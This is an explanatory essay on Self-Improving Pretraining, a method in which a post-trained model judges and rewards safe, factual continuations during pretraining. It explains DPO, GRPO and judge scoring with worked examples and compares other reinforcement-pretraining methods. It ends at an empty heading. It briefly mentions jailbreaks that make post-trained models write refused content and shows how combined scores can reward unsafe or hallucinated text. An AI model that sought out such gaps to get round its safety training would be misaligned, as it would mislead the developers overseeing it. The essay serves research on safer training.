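# Rewarding safe and factual continuations during pretraining, with a post-trained model as judge

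## How language models are trained, and where safety and factuality usually enter

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train it in stages. The longest stage, pretraining, fits the network to trillions of words of mostly human-written text. Later stages, collectively called post-training, teach it to answer questions, decline dangerous requests and mostly get its facts right. Most of the deliberate work on safety and factuality happens in post-training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, proposes moving part of that work into pretraining. Its method, Self-Improving Pretraining, has the model write continuations of pretraining documents and rewards the ones that an already post-trained model judges best.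 Others would rather leave the work in post-training.

### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program splits the text into tokens, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes as the basic units of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer string is split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model can receive as D, EEP, SEE and K.

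Pretraining needs no human labels. Xiao and Zhu file it under self-supervised learning, because the text supplies its own answers: at every position in a document, the token that really comes next is already there. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network so that the real one gets a little more. For a document of $T$ tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

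$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the terms after the bar are the tokens before $x_t$, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns. The sum is the next-token loss, which papers also call cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood (NLL). A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

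The penalty is smallest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose some opening occurs many times in that text, and a fraction $q$ of those occurrences continue with a false claim while the rest continue with a true one. If the model puts probability $p$ on the false claim, its average loss is $-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. This result doesn't depend on which claim is true. Similarly, if 30% of the replies to a certain kind of forum post are insults, a model that minimised the loss perfectly would write an insult 30% of the time.

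*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to be aware of the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers about it. Models do repeat falsehoods from their training text, which Kalai and colleagues classify as "garbage in, garbage out".

### A false answer from accurate text

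Cleaning up the training text would not be enough to stop a model from making false statements. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A language model can generate false birthdays even if every birthday in its training corpus is correct. From thousands of biographies, it learns that a date follows the words "was born on", and from the many pages that mention Einstein's birthday, it learns his date. But if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, no pattern links the name to a day, and the model minimizes its loss by giving each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365. The model generates text by sampling from these probabilities, so it produces a date in the same confident form as a true one, and that date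 is wrong about 364 times in 365. The model is also unlikely to say that it doesn't know the birthday, because biographers seldom write that they don't know when their subject was born.

A language model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Kalai and colleagues derive a statistical lower bound on such errors. Tan and colleagues, who want to intervene during pretraining, also accept that a model can hallucinate no matter how factual its training data is, because a continuation can be probable without being grounded in reality.

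### From raw text to an assistant

Few developers publish the whole sequence of training stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) even breaks down the time spent training its 32-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | Training material | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, from crawled sources and academic PDFs among others | 44.5 days |
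| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs: code, maths, question answering, instructions, reasoning traces | 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | 1 day |
| Post-training | example answers, preference pairs, prompts for reinforcement learning | 9 days |

The cluster had 1,024 H100 processors, though pretraining used only half of them for its first nine and a half days. At two dollars per processor-hour, training would cost about $2.75 million in total. The nine days of post-training include repeated runs at different settings, so the final model accounts for only part of that time. A method that raises the cost per token of pretraining therefore adds to what is already the most expensive stage.

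Mid-training is the most loosely defined of these terms. *OctoThinker* (2025) relays a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on data more specialised than the pretraining mix, with fewer tokens than pretraining and more than post-training. Ettinger and colleagues include instructions and reasoning traces in their mid-training data to prepare the model for what follows, so the boundary with post-training is already somewhat blurred. Continued pretraining means further training on raw text from a model that has already been pretrained, and researchers often use it as a cheaper substitute for a full pretraining run.

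The effect of post-training is easiest to see by comparing a base model's output with a post-trained model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two models of the same size the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The base model got the fact right, but it kept writing text like that of a web page because its loss had trained it to do so.

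Lambert sorts post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning applies the next-token loss to example answers, which teaches the model to answer. Preference fine-tuning teaches it which of several answers people prefer, and includes much of the safety training. Lambert cites models that are both helpful and harmless as an early success of this method. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training also often aims to improve factuality by reducing hallucinations, and it does reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

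Developers do some safety work before pretraining by filtering out some of the worst documents, but they then train the model with the same loss on every document that remains.

### Learning from given text and from one's own

During pretraining and instruction fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens of an existing text, so a wrong prediction at position 10 doesn't change the context for position 11. In use, the model continues its own output, and a wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists it as one cause of hallucination. The survey also points to a shortage of negative examples, since ordinary training text does little to mark what a model should avoid writing.

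Reinforcement learning addresses both problems, at least in principle. The model writes something, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe this as guess-and-check. One of the simplest algorithms, REINFORCE, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, A(x, y)\right]$$

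where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The model in training is the policy model, $\pi_\theta$, and each response it generates is a rollout. The formula contains the same negative log-probability as the next-token loss, with two changes. The text $y$ now comes from the model itself, and it carries a weight $A$, the advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. A rollout that beats the average becomes more probable; one that falls short becomes less so. The score also belongs to the response as a whole, so the model need not match any particular wording, a contrast with per-token imitation that Lambert stresses.

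Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and scores them. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely, while capping the incentive for large changes and penalizing drift from a reference model.

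There is some evidence that training works better with fresh rollouts. DeepSeekMath compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct solutions, one using solutions from the initial model and the other using solutions from the current model as it trained. The two versions performed similarly at first. Later, the version trained on fresh solutions did clearly better on two benchmarks, presumably because the old solutions no longer resembled what the model would write.

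Tsilivis and colleagues offer a starker case in a toy setting. They trained small networks from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits (whether the count of one kind of bit is odd or even), with intermediate steps written out in only a quarter of the training sequences. After some ten million sequences of next-token prediction, a network that always picked its most likely token was still no more accurate than chance. Switching to reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised accuracy rapidly, using a tiny fraction as many additional samples, but it could fail if they switched too early. The numbers won't carry over to safety, which lacks the exact answers that parity has. The concern about timing probably will, because reinforcement learning can only reward good rollouts if the model sometimes produces them, and a model at the start of pretraining produces gibberish.

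### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from comparisons. Someone or something has looked at two responses to the same prompt and marked one as better. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a model can learn from such pairs directly, without a separate reward model, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

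The symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage.
- $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the values that the right-hand formula gives for the preferred and the dispreferred response.
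- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the policy may move from the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

The fraction inside $\Delta_i$ is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start it equals 1 for both responses, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred response then doubles in probability while the other halves, the loss falls to about 0.63. Training keeps widening the gap between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

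Original DPO uses a fixed set of human-labeled pairs. Online DPO creates new pairs during training by scoring several candidates and taking the best as $y_w$ and the worst as $y_l$. The formula doesn't require the policy model to have generated either of them, so a passage from a real document can be the winner or the loser. Tan and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring DPO to GRPO, which trains on the policy's own rollouts.

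### A language model as the judge

A simple program can check a sum, but not whether a paragraph is safe, accurate or good. Paying people to read billions of paragraphs is impractical, so the judge is usually another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice and tested it on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the test did not use GPT-4's verdicts as training rewards, which would have made judging much harder.

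A pointwise judge gives a single text a score or a verdict, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two texts. Tan and colleagues use a pointwise judge for safety, giving it a passage and asking for brief reasoning and then a yes or no. For quality, they use a pairwise judge, giving it the opening of a document with two continuations and asking first which is more coherent.

Pairwise judging tends to agree better with people, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), because the judge can compare the two texts directly. However, 16 candidates need 120 pairwise judgments, compared with 16 pointwise ones. The pairwise total rises to 240 if the developer shows every pair in both orders, a common precaution against judges that favour whichever text comes first. Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise judging can miss subtle differences and that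 its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

Pairwise verdicts can also be converted into scores. The judge compares every candidate with every other, and each candidate's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Papers that compare two models calculate a win rate in the same way, as the percentage of cases in which the judge prefers one model's text to the other's, so 50% means the models are tied.

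These methods were all developed for post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concludes that a model good enough at prediction may need post-training to curb its hallucinations about facts that tend to appear only once in the training text. Tan and colleagues argue that post-training may be too late, because it is not guaranteed to correct what a model learned in pretraining.

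## The case for rewarding judged continuations, and how the method works

Tan and colleagues argue that post-training may come too late, because pretraining shapes a model's core behaviour and the patterns a network learns first strongly affect what it can do later. Deleting bad text before pretraining wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that never sees bad passages in training doesn't learn to recover from them. Developers already have post-trained models that can recognise safe or accurate passages, and these could provide a better training signal than raw text does. They therefore conclude that such a model should supervise the pretraining of the next one.

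### How much the premises carry

Neither post-training nor pretraining with a judge offers a guarantee, so the case for the proposal depends on whether correcting a model during pretraining works better than correcting it afterwards. To argue that it does, Tan and colleagues point to jailbreaks, prompts that get a post-trained model to write what its developers trained it to refuse. They read these as a sign that safety training generalizes poorly to unfamiliar inputs. Jailbreaks do expose gaps in post-training, but they don't show whether earlier training would close those gaps.

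They also cite *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a case study of where cognitive biases in language models come from. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, such as choosing differently when the same choice is worded differently. Such errors are quite different from a threat or a made-up date, so the study supports the premise by analogy at best. Its title also suggests that fine-tuning has some influence.

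The premise about deletion is that filtering leaves a model unable to handle unsafe input. Tan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, *Recipes for Safety in Open-Domain Chatbots*, for this view. Suppose a man complains in a forum thread about a neighbour's barking dog and the replies turn vicious. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to continue such a thread viciously. Filtering out the thread avoids this but also removes the opening, so when a user eventually types something like it, the model has to continue a kind of text it has hardly seen. Tan and colleagues' method keeps the hostile opening and changes what the model learns to write after it.

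This is a reasonable case only against deletion, because a developer who rewrote the end of the thread or labelled it as hostile would also keep the opening.

The last premise, that an existing model makes a good supervisor, is somewhat odd because the judge owes its good behaviour to post-training, which the argument treats as insufficient. Both claims can be true if recognising a bad passage is easier than never writing one. That seems plausible, since a judge answers a narrow question about a finished text, while a writer has to avoid every kind of error for every kind of prompt. But the new model inherits any faults that the judge fails to recognise.

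A separate model judges the policy model's continuations. In the experiments, the policy model has 1.4 billion parameters, and the judges have 8 billion or about 120 billion. The "self" in Self-Improving Pretraining makes sense if it refers to a developer's line of models, in which an older model helps to train a newer one.

Tan and colleagues concede that their method is slower than next-token prediction, especially with rollouts. But they expect computing power to keep growing, while the supply of human text may not. Once developers reach this "data wall", they will gain little from more next-token prediction, and a method that uses extra computation to get more signal from the same documents might then be worthwhile.

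### Three sources of candidates

A training step begins by cutting a document at some point. The policy model receives the text before the cut, called the prefix. The next 128 tokens, roughly a hundred English words, are called the suffix. The prefix and continuation together can be up to 2,048 tokens long.

Ordinary pretraining uses only the original suffix as the continuation. Self-Improving Pretraining can add a rewritten one. Tan and colleagues give the prefix and suffix to a separate model, the rewriter, and prompt it to write a better continuation of about the same length. It should correct false statements and replace an unsafe reply with one that is as safe as possible while still being useful. If the original is already good, the rewriter should copy it. They put the last five words of the prefix in front of the suffix so that the rewrite follows smoothly from the prefix. They trained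 the rewriter with separate rewards for copying safe suffixes and for repairing unsafe ones.

The policy model writes the remaining candidates, called rollouts. It writes up to 16 for each prefix, sampling at temperature 1, so it draws each token from its own probabilities without making likely tokens even likelier. The rollouts can therefore differ a good deal, and the judge needs that variety to have a meaningful choice.

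Not every run uses every kind of candidate:

| Run | Candidates for each prefix | Scores added | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, continued pretraining | original suffix, 16 rollouts | safety and quality | online DPO |
| Factuality, continued pretraining | 16 rollouts | factuality and quality | online DPO |
| Quality, continued pretraining | 16 rollouts | quality only | online DPO |
| Safety, from scratch | one rollout and a rewrite, or the original suffix and a rewrite | safety and quality | reward-filtered NLL |

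The main safety run thus leaves out the rewrite, although Tan and colleagues also tried a pool containing the suffix, the rewrite and 16 rollouts. In the factuality run, the original suffix isn't a candidate, but the judge uses it as a reference when checking the rollouts.

### From verdicts to one number

A candidate's quality score is its share of wins in the pairwise comparisons. In a pool of 16, a candidate that wins 12 of its 15 comparisons scores 0.8. The runs for quality and factuality process 256 prefixes at a time, so each training step requires 30,720 comparisons.

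This score is relative to the other rollouts in the pool. Every comparison is worth exactly one point, so the quality scores in a pool always average 0.5, however good or bad the writing is, and the best of 16 poor rollouts can still score 1.

A candidate's safety score is 1 if the judge rates it safe and 0 if unsafe, so all the candidates in a pool can get the same score. The judge doesn't see the prefix at this point, so it might rate a continuation such as "Yes, and do it tonight" as safe even when the prefix describes a plan to hurt someone.

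The factuality judge receives the prefix and the original suffix, which it is instructed to treat as accurate. It may also draw on general knowledge. It gives a continuation 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one, such as a small invention, and 0 for a definite one, such as a clear factual error or a contradiction of the original. Odd storytelling and wandering off topic don't count as hallucinations if the content is plausible.

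Tan and colleagues then add the scores. For a candidate $y$,

$$s(y) = q(y) + g(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is its quality score and $g(y)$ is its safety score or its factuality score. Safety alone would make a poor target, because nonsense is safe. When they trained a model on its own rollouts with no judge at all, it ended up writing exactly that.

The last choice is how to use the totals in training. Online DPO pairs the candidates with the highest and lowest totals, so in the main safety run 15 of the 17 candidates aren't used directly in the update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier FAIR study, also pairs best with worst, citing simplicity and stability. Reward-filtered NLL keeps only the candidate with the highest total and applies the ordinary next-token loss to it.

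### One training step with invented numbers

The texts, verdicts and probabilities in this example are invented. The prefix is the start of the thread about the barking dog. In the original suffix, someone urges the man to hurt the dog. The policy model writes three rollouts: one advises him to keep a log of the noise and take it to the council, one threatens the neighbour, and one repeats "the dog" until it reaches the token limit. The judge compares every pair of the four candidates, making six comparisons in total and three for each candidate. It finds the original suffix the most coherent, followed by the advice, the threat and the repetition.

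| Candidate | Comparisons won | Quality | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Advice | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Threat | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Babble | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The advice has the highest total and the threat the lowest, so they form the pair for DPO. Training has been going on for a while, and the policy model has moved away from its frozen reference model. The advice has a log-probability of −310 under the policy and −318 under the reference, so $\Delta_w = 8$. The threat has −305 under the policy and −300 under the reference, so $\Delta_l = -5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is

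$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (8 - (-5))\big) = -\log \sigma(1.3) = -\log 0.786 \approx 0.24$$

The update makes the advice more probable and the threat less so. It is fairly weak because the policy already ranks this pair correctly. The derivative of the loss contains the factor $\sigma(-1.3)$, which is about 0.21, compared with 0.5 for a policy identical to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weighting could cause a language model to degenerate.

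Reward-filtered NLL would train only on the advice. Its loss would be 310, or about 2.4 per token, and the update would make the advice more probable. The threat would become less probable only indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to one.

The original reply, which is fluent but cruel, has the same total score as the babble, which is harmless but useless. On safety alone, the original reply would tie with the threat for last place. Its quality score raises it above last place, and the training step does not make it less probable.

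With a single yes-or-no verdict on safety, the damage is limited. Quality can't exceed 1, so an unsafe candidate can tie with a safe one but never outscore it. The from-scratch runs use pools of two, though, where that tie would occur every time the unsafe text was better written.

The limit disappears once the safety score can take values between 0 and 1. In a later experiment with much the same safety setup, Tan and colleagues collect eight safety verdicts and eight quality verdicts for each candidate and average each set. Suppose the original reply were a sneering joke about the dog's future instead of open incitement, and six of its eight safety verdicts were "safe". Its total would be 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, ahead of the advice at 1.67. Training would then make the joke more probable, even though a quarter of its safety verdicts were "unsafe".

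Factuality scores include a middle value, so even with single verdicts, a rollout with a possible hallucination can outscore an accurate one. In a pool of 16, a rollout with a possible hallucination that wins 14 of its 15 comparisons gets 0.5 + 0.93 = 1.43, while an accurate but clumsy rollout that wins three gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

Tan and colleagues suggest summing the safety, factuality and quality scores. They expect no great difficulty, since they have already combined quality with each of the other two. But each added score reduces the influence of the others. For example, an unsafe passage that is accurate and wins every quality comparison would total 2, more than the 1.83 for a safe passage that has a possible hallucination and wins one comparison in three. A developer who cared most about safety could give it a larger weight, or rank by safety first and use quality only to break ties.

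Every candidate in a pool can also be unsafe. Suppose the original suffix is unsafe and the prefix is so hostile that nine in ten of the policy model's rollouts are unsafe too. With one rollout, the judge has no safe option 90% of the time. With 16 independent rollouts, that falls to about 19%. In those cases the judge picks the best-written unsafe passage, and training makes that passage more probable. A rewrite would usually supply a safe option, which is a reason to include one for hostile documents even if it adds little elsewhere.

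### Learning from text that the policy did not write

In the example, the policy model wrote both texts in the pair. In other steps, the best or worst candidate is the original suffix or a rewrite. REINFORCE and GRPO can't easily use such text because they average over what the policy itself tends to write. To include text from another source, the trainer would have to weight it by the policy's probability of writing it, divided by the probability that its actual author would write it. That second probability is unknown for human-written text such as a forum post.

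DPO gets around this through a fact about the best possible policy. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of post-training: earn a high reward $r$ without drifting too far from the reference model. The policy $\pi^*$ that strikes the best balance satisfies

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible continuation. It is far too large to compute, but it depends only on the prefix. For two continuations of the same prefix, subtracting one equation from the other cancels it:

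$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

Here both values of $\Delta$ are for $\pi^*$. DPO also assumes a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers one text to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Combining this model with the equation gives the DPO loss. The equation holds for any continuation, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote $y_w$ or $y_l$. Training requires only the judge's preference and the probability of each text under the policy and the reference, which the two models can compute for any text.

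Lanchantin and colleagues count this among DPO's advantages, but they also note as a drawback that no theorem establishes how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls. The worked step suggests why. The loss there came from a gap of 13 between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$. If the advice had become less probable than under the reference, with $\Delta_w = -5$, and the threat much less probable, with $\Delta_l = -18$, the gap would still be 13 and the loss still 0.24, even though the model would be writing good advice less often than before.

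That DPO can use a text from anywhere doesn't mean that a fixed stock of texts is enough. Lanchantin and colleagues compared the alternatives by post-training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on real user prompts. A reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with a baseline's on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The win rates, adjusted for answer length, were these:

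| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3 |
| DPO on pairs collected before training | 53.2 |
| DPO, generating model refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| DPO, generating model refreshed at every step | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 75.2 |

Fresh rollouts accounted for a large part of the gain, though they didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. Online DPO's lead over GRPO is less certain. On another test, Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO scored slightly higher, 54.3 to 50.4, and the study reports the two methods as comparable. These results are decent support for choosing online DPO when some of the candidates aren't the model's own rollouts. However, the comparison started with a model that could already follow instructions, and a model early in pretraining produces much weaker text.

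### From borrowed text to the model's own

That difference matters most at the beginning of training, as the parity experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues suggested. A judge could rank 16 strings of near-random tokens from an untrained network, and training would raise the probability of the least bad one.

The original suffix and the rewrite get around this, since both are fluent from the first step. With reward-filtered NLL, when the original suffix has the highest total, the update is ordinary next-token training on that chunk of the document. When the rewrite does, the update is next-token training on text that another model has cleaned up. The policy model learns from its own writing only when a rollout has the highest total. The same rule therefore produces something close to conventional pretraining at first and reinforcement learning later, without an engineer having to decide when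 to switch.

Tan and colleagues tracked how often the judge chose a rollout over a suffix or rewrite during training. Both when training from scratch and in continued pretraining, the judge chose suffixes and rewrites more often early on, then increasingly chose rollouts as the policy model improved. The researchers suggest that training could begin with suffixes and rewrites alone, to avoid spending compute on rollouts while they are still worthless.

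A rising share means that rollouts are improving relative to the other candidates by the judge's standards. The level of the share is harder to interpret, because a rollout can win without the model writing better than people do. The level depends on the size of the pool. If the judge chose at random, a single rollout against a single rewrite would win half the time, while 16 rollouts against one suffix would win about 94% of the time. The safety score also helps rollouts whenever the original text is unsafe. In the worked step, the advice finished ahead of a human reply that the judge had found more coherent.

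### Rewarding a passage instead of a token

Next-token prediction trains the model on 128 separate predictions from a 128-token suffix, while Self-Improving Pretraining trains it on one comparison between whole passages. This changes which differences between texts affect what the model learns.

Suppose a biography continues "He was born in Leeds in 1952." The next-token loss penalizes a model for assigning more probability to "Born in 1952, he came from Leeds", although both sentences state the same facts. It also treats a wrong digit in the year much like an unexpected comma, as one badly predicted token among many. A factuality judge can accept the paraphrase and give the wrong year a lower score. Truth and safety are mostly properties of whole statements, so it makes sense to reward them at that level.

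Scoring the longer unit also rewards an opening for what it leads to. A good reply to the man with the noisy neighbour might begin by agreeing that he has every right to be furious, and then suggest going to the council. The threat could open in the same way, so the first half alone doesn't show that the reply is safe. Rewarding the whole passage makes both the opening and the suggestion that follows more likely. This is the kind of recovery from a bad prefix that a model needs, according to the argument against deletion.

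Judging whole passages gives a coarse signal. If the preferred passage contains a false sentence, the update makes that sentence more probable along with the true ones, and any good sentences in the dispreferred passage become less probable. Over many pairs these wrong updates should partly cancel out, because false sentences will appear more often in dispreferred passages. They won't cancel out if the judge keeps missing the same kind of error. The judge is also given nothing after the 128th token, so a passage that is building up to something harmful but hasn't reached it by then can be scored as safe.

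### When a user needs unsafe text

A model that learns to steer every hostile opening towards safety will also do so for a screenwriter. A film script may need a convincing villain, and a judge would often rate that villain's lines unsafe. Tan and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They cite *Too Good to Be Bad* (2025), in which Yi and colleagues report that language models fail at playing villains. Tan and colleagues think fine-grained control over safety is probably better than removing the ability to write such text.

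They suggest using control tokens, special markers that tell the model which kind of text to produce. During training the model would see both kinds, each with its own marker, and whoever runs the finished model could switch between them. In a step like the one with the barking dog, the trainer might put one marker before the prefix and score the candidates as above, then put the other before the same prefix and leave out the safety score. Korbak and colleagues reported success with control tokens during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A model trained this way would still be able to write the threat to the neighbour, and its safety would depend on who can set the marker.

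## The case for rewarding agreement with the original text

A trainer can do reinforcement learning on pretraining text without a judge of quality, by hiding the next words of a document, having the model predict them, and using the hidden words as the answer key. Four papers from 2025 build on this kind of matching reward, all with the aim of improving reasoning. The model first writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, and training favours the chains that lead to good predictions. Tan and colleagues object that matching the original is often the wrong goal, because the original may be poor, unsafe or false.

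### A reward for the right next token

Suppose a document reads "The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at" and continues with "15:45". In ordinary pretraining the model has to predict 15:45 without any working. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), who call their method Reinforcement Pre-Training, let it do the addition first. The model writes eight responses for the same position, each with a chain of thought and a prediction $y$. Each response earns

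$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = x_{\geq t}[1{:}l] \text{ and } l \in \mathcal{L} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_{\geq t}$ is the true continuation in bytes, $l$ is the length of the prediction, and $\mathcal{L}$ contains the lengths at which a token of the true continuation ends. A prediction may cover several tokens, but it earns nothing if it stops partway through one. "3.45 pm" earns nothing either, although it is the same time. GRPO then makes the successful responses more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that position.

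Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. They trained it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, and used a small model to skip the tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest positions in held-out text, the trained model got 23.75% of tokens right. The starting model got 20.43% right when it predicted directly and 1.41% when it reasoned first. So reasoning greatly reduced accuracy before training and modestly improved it afterward, at least on mathematical text. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, point out that a model which already reasons and follows instructions is well past pretraining, despite the method's name.

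Ordinary pretraining is itself a kind of matching reward, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show by rewriting the next-token loss as reinforcement learning. If the model samples a token $a$ where the document has $x_t$, the implied reward is

$$r(a) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[a = x_t]}{\pi_\theta(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The numerator is 1 if the token matches the original text and 0 otherwise. A matching token that had probability 0.1 therefore gets a reward of 10, and any other token gets 0, however sensible it is. Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely the model samples unlikely tokens. Reinforcement Pre-Training doesn't include this division, but without its chain of thought it would otherwise be close to ordinary pretraining.

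### A reward for the right sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, compare meanings instead of bytes. Their model reasons and then predicts the next sentence, $\hat{s}_i$. A second language model, $G_{\text{rm}}$, checks it against the real text $s_i$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G_{\text{rm}}(\hat{s}_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

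In some exercises the hidden sentence comes from the middle of a passage, and the model also sees the sentence after it.

At first the prediction had to match the content of the next sentence exactly. This was too strict, because some sentences contain a single formula and others a whole solution, and the model often wrote more than one sentence's worth. Li and colleagues then gave $G_{\text{rm}}$ several of the following sentences and accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of that text. Training became more stable and the results improved.

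Li and colleagues' method raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The lower score was measured after a round of instruction fine-tuning, which the method needs before it can start. They did not compare their method with next-token prediction using the same amount of computation. Some of the gain could therefore come from further training on well-chosen text, which included curated mathematics questions.

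### A reward for a useful thought

A reward of 0 or 1 can't distinguish a thought that nearly led to the right token from a useless one. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead measure how much a thought $c$ helps the model predict the real token:

$$r(c) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{p_{\text{avg}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the document's token after the thought. The denominator is its probability without any thought, according to a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions. If that average gives 15:45 a probability of 0.05 and a correct addition raises it to 0.8, the reward is $\log 16$, about 2.8. If an incorrect addition lowers the probability to 0.01, the reward is about −1.6. Training uses these rewards to adjust only the tokens of the model's thoughts, with no separate next-token loss.

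This takes a lot of compute. In the standard setting, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it may generate more than 32,000 tokens to learn from a single token of a document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues picked only one token per document, at random.

They also ran the comparison that Li and colleagues left out, against ordinary next-token training with about the same computation. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they trained one copy on 170 million tokens with their method and another on 6 billion tokens with next-token training. The first averaged 43.4 on mathematics and science tests and the second 38.0. In another comparison with equal computation, their method scored 42.9 and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7. This test was harder for Reinforcement Pre-Training than the original one, because it started from a base model without the reasoning skills of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

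The advantage is less consistent in a larger model. After identical post-training, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with RLP averaged 68.1, compared with 65.3 for its baseline. But on science questions scored over four sampled runs, it scored lower than the baseline, 64.8 to 66.9.

### A reward for selected tokens

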